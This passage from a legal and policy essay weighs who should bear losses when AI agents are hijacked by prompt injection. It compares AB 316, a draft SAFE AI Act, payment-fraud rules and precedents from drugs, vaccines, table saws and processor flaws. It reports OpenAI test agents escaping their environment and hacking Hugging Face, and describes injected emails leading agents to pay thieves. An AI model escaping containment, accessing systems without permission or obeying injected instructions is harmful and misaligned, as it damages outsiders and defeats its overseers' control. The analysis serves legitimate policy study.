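Losses to outsiders are harder to deal with. A contract between two parties cannot take away a third party's rights, so the furniture maker's terms with its seller do not reduce what either might owe the timber supplier. One reader of Ball's essay objected that the liability debate is mainly about injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for compensating bystanders, but under a shield against tort claims, an injured outsider would depend on a promise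 negotiated by two companies that have an incentive to keep it small. Companies should be free to divide a loss by contract only after the outsider has been paid.

### California's AB 316 and the SAFE AI Act draft

Since 1 January 2026, California has not let a company sued by an outsider argue in its defence that nobody told the agent to do what it did. Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

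AB 316 removes one excuse for developers, sellers and deployers alike but, as Yao observes, sets no rule for dividing responsibility among them. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame each other. The law also matters less for prompt injection than for other failures, because the obvious defence to a hijacking is that a criminal caused it, and AB 316 still allows that argument.

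The SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal, would go further and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not override stronger state laws. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline in November 2026, and a discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it as one of the two most comprehensive AI bills so far in Congress.

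How the rule applies to hijacked agents would depend largely on the word "unintended". A developer never intends its model to leak a stranger's address, but the attacker does. Outsiders would therefore have a claim after a successful injection if the final text covered actions that the developer did not intend, but not if it covered only actions that nobody intended. Either way, a rule about third parties would not protect the furniture maker, which is a customer. A rule that always holds the developer liable first would also sometimes leave the loss with someone other than the cheapest cost avoider, unless the developer could recover its payment from a deployer that had switched off the limits.

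### The suits against OpenAI

The first big court cases about the conduct of AI agents do not involve prompt injection. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instructions from any outside attacker. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

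Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September under California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system without permission. The group cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that its agents, rather than the company, did the hacking. The group wants the court to prevent further attacks, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

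California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in tests. The state wants an injunction, OpenAI's gains from the alleged violations, and fines of $2,500 for each one. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has.

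These cases could show how much AB 316 achieves, but they may be a poor guide to cases about hijacked agents. OpenAI trained the models, ran them and chose the safeguards, so the court has no separate deployer or criminal to consider. A developer whose customer's agent obeyed a thief could argue that its case differs on each of these points. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic, too, described liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question in September.

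Hugging Face, the company that was hacked, is not one of the two claimants. Its chief executive asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI had agreed to neither when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In such cases the hacked company pays for the cleanup, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). If a well-known technology company has to ask a wealthy, identified intruder for compensation as a favour, a timber supplier is unlikely to do better.

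### How payment law divides losses from fraud

Banks and their customers have faced the same problem for decades, because card thieves are no easier to find than email thieves. American law has limited a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50 since the 1970s. For debit cards and electronic transfers from personal accounts, the limit is $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of noticing, and $500 after that. A customer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything stolen afterwards.

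These limits follow Calabresi's logic closely. Customers bear enough of the loss to give them a reason to report a missing card, because only they know it is missing. The bank bears the rest, because only the bank can redesign the card or look for suspicious patterns in millions of payments. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson compared this with Britain, where for years banks could blame customers for disputed cash withdrawals, and they grew careless and fraud spread.

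American businesses have much weaker protection. If a bank and a business agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business normally bears the loss from a false payment order.

The card rules do not help people who are tricked into making a payment themselves. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many of these victims up to £85,000 per claim, usually within five business days. The victim's bank may deduct up to £100, and the bank that received the money pays half of the reimbursement. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, though not if the customer was vulnerable to the scam. The rules cover transfers between British accounts by individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees.

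The boldest part of the scheme was making the receiving bank pay half. That bank had opened the thief's account, and before the reform it had little financial reason to check who was using it.

Britain's Payment Systems Regulator found that victims got back 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible cases in the scheme's first nine months. The scheme's effect on fraud is less clear so far. UK Finance, a trade body, reported that there were fewer such scams in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but that losses to them rose by 12 per cent.

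### Whether a hijacked agent's payment is authorised

All these rules distinguish payments the customer authorised from those they did not, and a hijacked agent's payment fits neither description well. OpenAI's terms direct users to their bank for payment errors, so it matters how the bank classifies such a payment.

The retired teacher whose agent sent €30,000 of her savings to a thief would say that she never agreed to the payment. Under EU law, her bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment, less up to €50 in some cases. The bank would reply that she gave the agent her credentials and told it to manage her savings, and that the order arrived in the agreed form. It might add that sharing her credentials was grossly negligent, in which case she could lose the refund even if the payment was unauthorised.

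American definitions raise similar doubts. Use of a credit card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A shop that receives an order from the cardholder's own agent has good reason to think the agent has authority. For bank transfers, the protection generally excludes payments by a person whom the customer has given the means of access. An AI agent is not a person, so a court would have to decide whether to treat it as one for this purpose, or as a tool of the customer or the thief.

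If the bank is right, the teacher has less protection than she would if the thief had stolen her password and made the same transfer. The British scheme might not cover her either, because it was written for customers whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment, and she was away from home and nobody deceived her. Her payment could therefore fall outside both sets of rules, because it counts as authorised under the first but not in the way the second requires.

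Legislators could close this gap by treating the deception of a customer's agent as the deception of the customer. Banks would then reimburse victims quickly, up to a limit, and recover part of the money from the agent's seller if the agent's default settings had let the payment through. This rule would also give banks a reason to issue separate credentials for agents.

The furniture maker has a dozen employees, so a scheme with Britain's size limit would still exclude it. Raising the limit would cost banks more, but a firm with one bookkeeper is no better than a household at judging a language model.

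## What other risky but permitted products show

Legislators let people send money electronically even though nobody can stop every fraud. They also let people take medicines with side effects, drink whiskey, cut wood with table saws and use computers whose processors can leak secrets. Any of these could serve as a model for the law on AI agents, but only if its danger resembles prompt injection in the ways that matter. Six questions help to compare them:

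- Can anyone remove the danger without losing the product?
- If not, is there a safer design?
- Did the people exposed to the danger understand and accept it?
- Does the product harm outsiders?
- Does an adversary cause the harm?
- How large is the benefit, and who receives it?

If nobody can make a product safer, charging the seller for every injury spreads the losses but does little to prevent them. If a safer design exists, liability gives the seller a reason to adopt it. Consent is a reason to leave a loss with the buyer who accepted the risk, but not with an outsider who didn't. A safety record is less reliable when a product has attackers, because they look for whatever the tests missed. A large benefit can justify protecting the seller from claims, especially if much of that benefit goes to people who never pay for the product.

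Most of the answers count against the furniture maker's agent. Nobody can remove current models' vulnerability to prompt injection, though limiting an agent's permissions makes the design safer for many tasks. Few buyers understand the danger, outsiders can lose money or privacy, and an attacker causes the harm on purpose. Most of the benefit goes to the firm that subscribes.

### Medicines and comment k

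Since 1965, American law has had a rule, called comment k, for products with a danger that cannot be fixed. It is a note to section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the section that set out strict liability for defective products. Henderson and Twerski (2023), in *Drug Design Liability*, place the comment within a longer effort by American courts to replace negligence with strict liability. The drafters of section 402A wanted to avoid punishing companies for selling dangerous but badly needed products.

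The main example in comment k was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could itself do serious harm. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, so patients were better off with the vaccine, and nobody knew how to make a safer one. Under comment k, the seller of such a product is not strictly liable for its side effects if the seller prepared it properly and gave a proper warning where one was needed. The product must also be useful, and its known risk must appear reasonable.

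*Unavoidably Unsafe Products* explains that, on a common reading of comment k, a victim can still sue the company for a negligent design or warning, and the company remains strictly liable for a manufacturing defect such as a contaminated batch.

Courts disagree about which products qualify. Torborg reports in *Design Defect Liability and Prescription Drugs* that most courts examined each drug separately, while a minority exempted every drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. California's highest court adopted a broad exemption in 1988. In a later ruling, reproduced by the legal research service Alexi, an appeal court explained that the maker of an unavoidably unsafe drug is liable only for manufacturing defects, ordinary negligence and failing to warn of a defect that it knew or should have known about.

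Bexis, who writes for a blog by lawyers who defend drug companies, goes further, arguing that a prescription medicine cannot have a defective design because comment k allows liability only for faults in preparation or warnings. *Prescription Drugs and Design Defect Liability* reports that most states limit the exemption to prescription drugs, but Bexis (2018) also lists decisions on medical devices, including one from a federal court in Alabama.

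The Third Restatement of 1998 protects drug makers even more. Under its test, a drug's design is defective only if no doctor who knew the risks and benefits would prescribe it to any class of patients. If courts applied an equivalent test to AI agents, almost every agent would pass, because even one far too dangerous for a bookkeeper may suit a student comparing laptop prices.

A seller could reasonably argue that the model alone fits comment k, since it is useful, its risk is known, and nobody can make it safe. The argument fails for an agent that can pay any account, because the seller can limit payments to a list of approved accounts without waiting for any advance in AI.

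Drug warnings also work differently from warnings about AI agents. A drug company usually warns a doctor, who knows the patient, has some training in judging risks, and can refuse to prescribe. The seller of an agent warns the user directly, such as a bookkeeper who clicks "accept", with no one in between to judge the risks or refuse.

A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has reviewed clinical trials and concluded that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Courts that exempt every approved drug rely on that review. No agency reviews office agents this way, so a court that exempted them would be relying on the seller's own judgement.

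### Approval before sale for AI

In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) proposes regulating AI the way the United States regulates medicines and medical devices. A public authority would review risky systems before sale, and people harmed afterwards could still sue under product liability law.

Sharkey wants both regulation and lawsuits because they produce different information. A clinical trial cannot include every kind of patient, so new side effects appear once a drug reaches a larger and more varied population. The FDA has limited resources to watch the 11,000 drugs on the market, and the manufacturers know more about them. The threat of lawsuits gives manufacturers a reason to keep testing and to report what they find, and the regulator can then tighten its requirements. Until legislators set up a review system for AI, Sharkey would use lawsuits, from which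 future regulators could also learn what to require.

Sharkey also discusses a Supreme Court case about turbines that a manufacturer sold without asbestos. Others later added parts containing it, but the Court held that the manufacturer could still have a duty to warn. By the same reasoning, a developer that sells a model with no tools might have to warn about the dangers of connecting it to a bank account, if the developer had reason to expect customers to do that.

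The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and this approach would transfer well to agents. A regulator could approve an agent for sorting mail but demand more evidence before approving it for payments.

Drug trials would be a poor model for testing agents. If a drug causes liver damage in one trial patient out of 10,000, it will probably do so at about the same rate in similar patients next year. The success rate of attacks on an agent can rise within a day if somebody publishes a new technique. Drug trials also take years, and developers now replace their models within months. A reviewer of agents should therefore give most weight to limits enforced by ordinary software, since a daily cap on payments still works after attackers change their methods.

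### The vaccine injury fund

Lawsuits drove several American vaccine manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s, and Congress feared shortages. A 1986 law requires people who believe a covered vaccine injured them to claim first from a public fund, the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. In return, manufacturers are generally immune from liability for unavoidable side effects of vaccines they made and labelled properly, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American policy. These conditions closely resemble those of comment k.

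A tax on vaccines finances the fund. According to HRSA (2025), the federal health agency that runs the programme, the tax is $0.75 per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella is taxed $2.25. The fund pays medical expenses, lost wages, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death. It also usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails.

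Claimants do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vaccine was defective. An official table lists injuries and the period after vaccination within which each must begin. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Claimants must prove causation for an injury outside the table, according to American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

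HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) reports that the fund paid out about $5.7 billion between 1988 and August 2026, including about $650 million for lawyers. Roughly half of the 26,670 claims decided by then had succeeded. American distributors supplied about 5.65 billion doses between 2006 and 2024, and 11,050 claims filed in those years led to compensation. That is about two per million doses, although HRSA's summary gives the figure as one. Decisions take two to three years on average, which is slower than the programme's founders hoped.

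A similar fund for prompt injection could collect a small levy on every agent subscription. In the earlier example of 100,000 subscribers and 50 thefts of €20,000 a year, an annual levy of €10 each would repay every victim, not counting the fund's running costs. The furniture maker would recover its money without proving negligence or a defect. The fund could also have its own version of the injury table, and presume a hijacking if the logs recorded a payment to an account that the agent had first encountered that day in an outsider's email.

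But vaccine injuries are much harder to fake than thefts. A dishonest owner could send their own firm's agent an invoice containing a prompt injection, let it pay an accomplice, and claim the money back from the fund. The fund would have to investigate suspicious claims, so honest victims would wait longer.

A flat levy would also do nothing to encourage safer agents. Influenza vaccines made up about 48 per cent of the doses in HRSA's figures and 75 per cent of the compensated claims, but the tax rate is the same for every disease. This matters little for vaccines, because the FDA regulates their safety separately. The levy on each agent should depend on what it is allowed to do, as an insurance premium can.

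Sellers of agents have a weaker case for the legal immunity that vaccine manufacturers received. Vaccines protect even people who never take them by slowing the spread of disease, so the public has a strong interest in keeping manufacturers in business. An agent that pays the furniture maker's invoices does little for anyone outside the firm.

### Alcohol, tobacco and knives

Comment i, another note to section 402A, deals with dangers that come from something a product has to have, such as a knife's sharp edge or the alcohol in whiskey. A product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what people in the community generally know. Good whiskey passes this test even though it makes people drunk and is especially harmful to alcoholics, but whiskey with a dangerous amount of fusel oil, a by-product of fermentation, does not.

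American courts have been reluctant to accept categorical liability, the theory that a court can condemn a whole type of product because its risks exceed its benefits. *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc.* (Torruella, 2011), a federal appeals ruling, gives several examples. In a cigarette case, the claimant argued only that cigarettes did more harm than good, not that the company could have made them safer, and the claim failed. Another court rejected a safer handgun design because it would have changed what the gun was for. A third refused to hold Volkswagen liable for selling a microbus that protected people less well in a crash than an ordinary car. Buyers could see that tradeoff, and many wanted a cheap vehicle with plenty of room.

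Sellers of agents would like courts to view an assistant with broad access like a convertible, which is less safe than a saloon car but gives some buyers what they want. The comparison is fair for a security engineer who switches off an agent's limits to experiment with it.

The argument that a danger is already apparent to users does not work for most users of AI agents, because hidden text in a web page is neither obvious nor commonly known. A cook can see a knife's blade without being warned about it, but a bookkeeper who has read every warning about prompt injection still cannot tell which of twenty emails contains an attack. Many users also do not know that a model may treat a sentence in a web page as an instruction, since no earlier office software behaved like that.

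Contaminated whiskey is a closer comparison. Drinkers may know that some bottles are bad but can't tell which ones. The comparison is still imperfect, because the seller of an agent did not plant the malicious instructions.

Most people have now heard of phishing, and in ten years they may find it just as obvious that an agent can be fooled. That would help sellers in American states that judge a design by what consumers expect. But users who know that attacks happen would still need some way to notice one or limit the damage.

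Common knowledge of a danger does not protect outsiders from it. Pedestrians know that drunk drivers are dangerous, but they have not consented to the risk. Legislators therefore punish drunk driving, and in many American states a victim can also sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer. Under a similar rule for agents, people whose records leaked could sue the business that recklessly gave its agent access to those records.

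### Table saws

A table saw cuts wood with a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface. For decades, the risk of losing a finger seemed an unavoidable part of using one. In 1999, the inventor Stephen Gass developed a safety device called SawStop. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), it detects the human body electrically and triggers a brake that stops the blade and pulls it below the table quickly enough to prevent a serious injury.

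Gass showed the device to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000, but none had adopted it by 2005. That year, Carlos Osorio, who worked for a flooring contractor, was cutting wood on a Ryobi saw his employer had bought for $179. His hand slipped into the blade, and he sued.

At the trial, Gass testified that SawStop would add less than $150 to the price of a saw. Ryobi answered that the device would make a small, portable saw heavier and much more expensive, and that wet wood could set it off by mistake. The jury awarded Osorio $1.5 million. It also found him 35 per cent at fault, because he had used neither the blade guard nor the guide for the wood. This did not reduce the award, since the jury had found Ryobi in breach of an implied warranty as well as negligent.

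On appeal, Ryobi argued that Osorio was really attacking every cheap, portable table saw, just as the smoker had attacked every cigarette. Torruella disagreed, because categorical liability arises only where nobody offers a safer alternative, and the jury had heard hours of testimony about one. Massachusetts law let the jury weigh the alternative's extra cost and weight against the danger. It did not matter that no big manufacturer used the safer device.

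SawStop therefore turned an accepted hazard into a design choice that a manufacturer had to defend, because a jury could now compare a conventional saw with a safer one. The conventional saw itself was no more dangerous than it had been in 1998.

Limits on permissions can do the same for agents. A seller can truthfully say that every competing model is also vulnerable to prompt injection, but it would still have to explain why its product pays new accounts without confirmation when another product requires it. The furniture maker would have a harder case than Osorio because it suffered a financial loss rather than a physical injury.

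Osorio also claimed that manufacturers had not adopted SawStop because they feared that if one of them did, the others would face more lawsuits for not doing so. The same fear could discourage sellers of agents from making strict limits the default, but it would be a poor reason for a court to excuse them.

Regulators have had less success with saws than Osorio did. According to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, CPSC began work on a rule in 2011 and proposed one in 2017. The proposal required that a saw cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a probe standing in for a finger when the probe approached the blade at one metre per second. Like a cap on an agent's payments, this standard was designed to limit the damage from each accident, on the assumption that accidents would happen.

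The commission revised the proposal in 2023 and withdrew it on 29 September 2025. Any future federal rule would need a new proposal. CPSC says the rule would have required a single patented technology and given its foreign owner a monopoly. The National Consumers League, which opposed the withdrawal, estimates that table saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost to society of more than $4 billion (Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*).

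The objection about a monopoly is much weaker for agents. Banks have offered lists of approved payees for years, so a rule requiring such lists would not force sellers to license a competitor's invention. But CPSC spent fourteen years on a rule without finishing it, which should worry anyone who expects regulators to keep up with AI.

### Processor flaws

In January 2018, researchers at Google and elsewhere announced two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, on the processors in most of the world's computers. Both exploit a technique called speculative execution, which the Northern District of California explains in detail in *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2024). A program often cannot decide its next step until it has fetched a value from memory, which is slow. The processor saves time by guessing the value and carrying on. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the work.

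The discarded work can leave traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker who can run a program on the same machine may be able to make the processor guess wrongly and read a secret, such as a password, before it discards the work. The attacker's program then measures how long it takes to read different parts of memory and works out the secret from the delays.

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) reports that billions of devices with Intel, AMD and ARM processors had a weakness that could leak data. *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) concludes that such leaks come from the methods that make processors fast, so they are not mere bugs. The researchers knew of no software fix that covered every case on the hardware of the time. Prompt injection similarly arises from what makes agents useful, their ability to understand and act on whatever they read.

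The chip makers told the public about the flaws before they had a complete fix. Google's researchers had informed them in mid-2017, and the companies kept the flaws secret for about seven months while they prepared partial fixes. Inside Privacy's *Court Dismisses Class Claims Related to Cyber Vulnerability Embargo* warns that if later lawsuits over the delay had succeeded, companies might have risked liability for working to fix a flaw before announcing it.

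Researchers have since found many variants, and the industry gives each important one its own name and advisory. Manufacturers could report prompt injection under the Cyber Resilience Act the same way, treating each new technique as a separate vulnerability within a known class.

The partial fixes slow processors down. For a variant found in 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich measured performance losses of up to 2.7 per cent with Intel's update and 1.6 to 8.3 per cent with software alternatives, according to HotHardware's *Intel CPUs Face Renewed Data Leak Threat As Spectre Mitigations Fall Short*. Buyers who sued Intel over a flaw called Downfall alleged losses of up to 50 per cent on some tasks.

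Software companies also changed their products so that a leak would reveal less. Google's Chrome browser, for example, began to run different websites in separate processes, so that a hostile site could reach fewer of the user's secrets. This uses more memory and does not change the processor, much as a payment limit does not make a model harder to fool.

Nearly nine years after the announcement, the problem is under control but not solved. AMD's *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) maintained in August that existing guidance still worked against one researcher's new methods. The same month, The Hacker News (2026) reported that other researchers had got past the default defences on an AMD processor.

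### What the buyers of flawed processors won

Buyers sued Intel, AMD and Apple soon after the announcement, mostly arguing that they had paid too much for insecure chips. They lost every case. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the claims against Intel in *In re Intel Corp. CPU Marketing, Sales Practices and Products Liability Litigation* (2023). Under California law, Intel had to disclose the flaws only if they were central to what a processor does. The judges accepted that buyers might care about security, but the chips had kept working as the "brains" of their computers, and nobody alleged that an attacker had exploited the flaws. The buyers also failed to show plausibly that the slowdown from the patches outweighed the protection the patches gave.

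The ruling is not binding precedent, and a second group of buyers sued over Downfall, a chip flaw that Intel acknowledged in 2023. Their case looked stronger because they had bought their chips after 2018. They alleged that Intel already knew about this type of flaw and had failed to redesign the chips properly. The Northern District of California dismissed the complaint in 2024 but let them amend it. Their negligence claim failed under the rule that generally bars such claims for purely economic loss, which also threatens the furniture maker's claim.

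In *Smith v. Intel Corporation* (2025), a judge in the Northern District of California dismissed the California claims for good. Claims under Oregon, Kansas, Illinois and Minnesota law survived only because Intel had not argued against them in enough detail.

These cases suggest that a firm would struggle to get a refund for an agent that is vulnerable but has never been attacked. The seller would say that the agent still pays invoices, just as Intel's chips still ran programs. The firm could reply that obeying only its owner is central to an agent's job, which is a better argument than the chip buyers had.

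The cases are a much weaker guide to what happens after a theft. The chip buyers wanted compensation for slow or overpriced processors, not for stolen data, so the judges never had to decide who should pay when an attacker succeeds. Spectre is also harder to exploit than prompt injection, because the attacker has to run a program on the victim's machine, while the furniture maker's attacker only had to send an email.

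### Scoring the precedents

None of these products matches an AI agent on all six tests. The last column of the table shows which of the five views on how to treat agents each precedent best supports.

| Product | Can anyone remove the danger? | Is there a safer design? | Did those exposed consent? | Are outsiders harmed? | Is there an adversary? | Benefit | View it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
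| AI agents | Not in current models | Often, by limiting permissions | Seldom with understanding | Yes | Yes | Mostly to the buyer | |
| Medicines | Often not | Sometimes | Usually, with a doctor's advice | Seldom | No | Can save the patient's life | Duty of care, combined with limits on use |
| Vaccines | Not entirely | Sometimes | Usually | Seldom | No | Very large, and shared with outsiders | Insurance |
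| Alcohol and tobacco | No | Seldom | Mostly, apart from addiction | Yes | No | Pleasure for the buyer | Disclosure |
| Knives | No | Seldom | Yes | Sometimes | Only when used as weapons | Large, mostly to the user | Disclosure |
| Table saws | Not entirely | Yes | Partly, since workers may not choose the saw | Seldom | No | Cheap, accurate cutting | Strict product liability |
| Processors | Not in existing chips | Yes, at some cost in speed | Seldom | Yes | Yes | Very large and widespread | Disclosure, with a duty to supply fixes |

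Processors are the product most like AI agents on the tests that concern the weakness itself, but their makers have so far escaped liability partly because few people could show that an attack had harmed them. If thefts through agents become common, sellers of agents will no longer be able to rely on that part of the precedent.

Table saws are the better guide to an agent's permissions, because the seller of a saw, like the seller of an agent, can reduce the harm without removing its cause. *Osorio* supports product liability most directly, though the jury also found negligence. The abandoned saw standard and the FDA's approval of drugs for particular uses both support enforced limits, but only the FDA has kept such limits in force.
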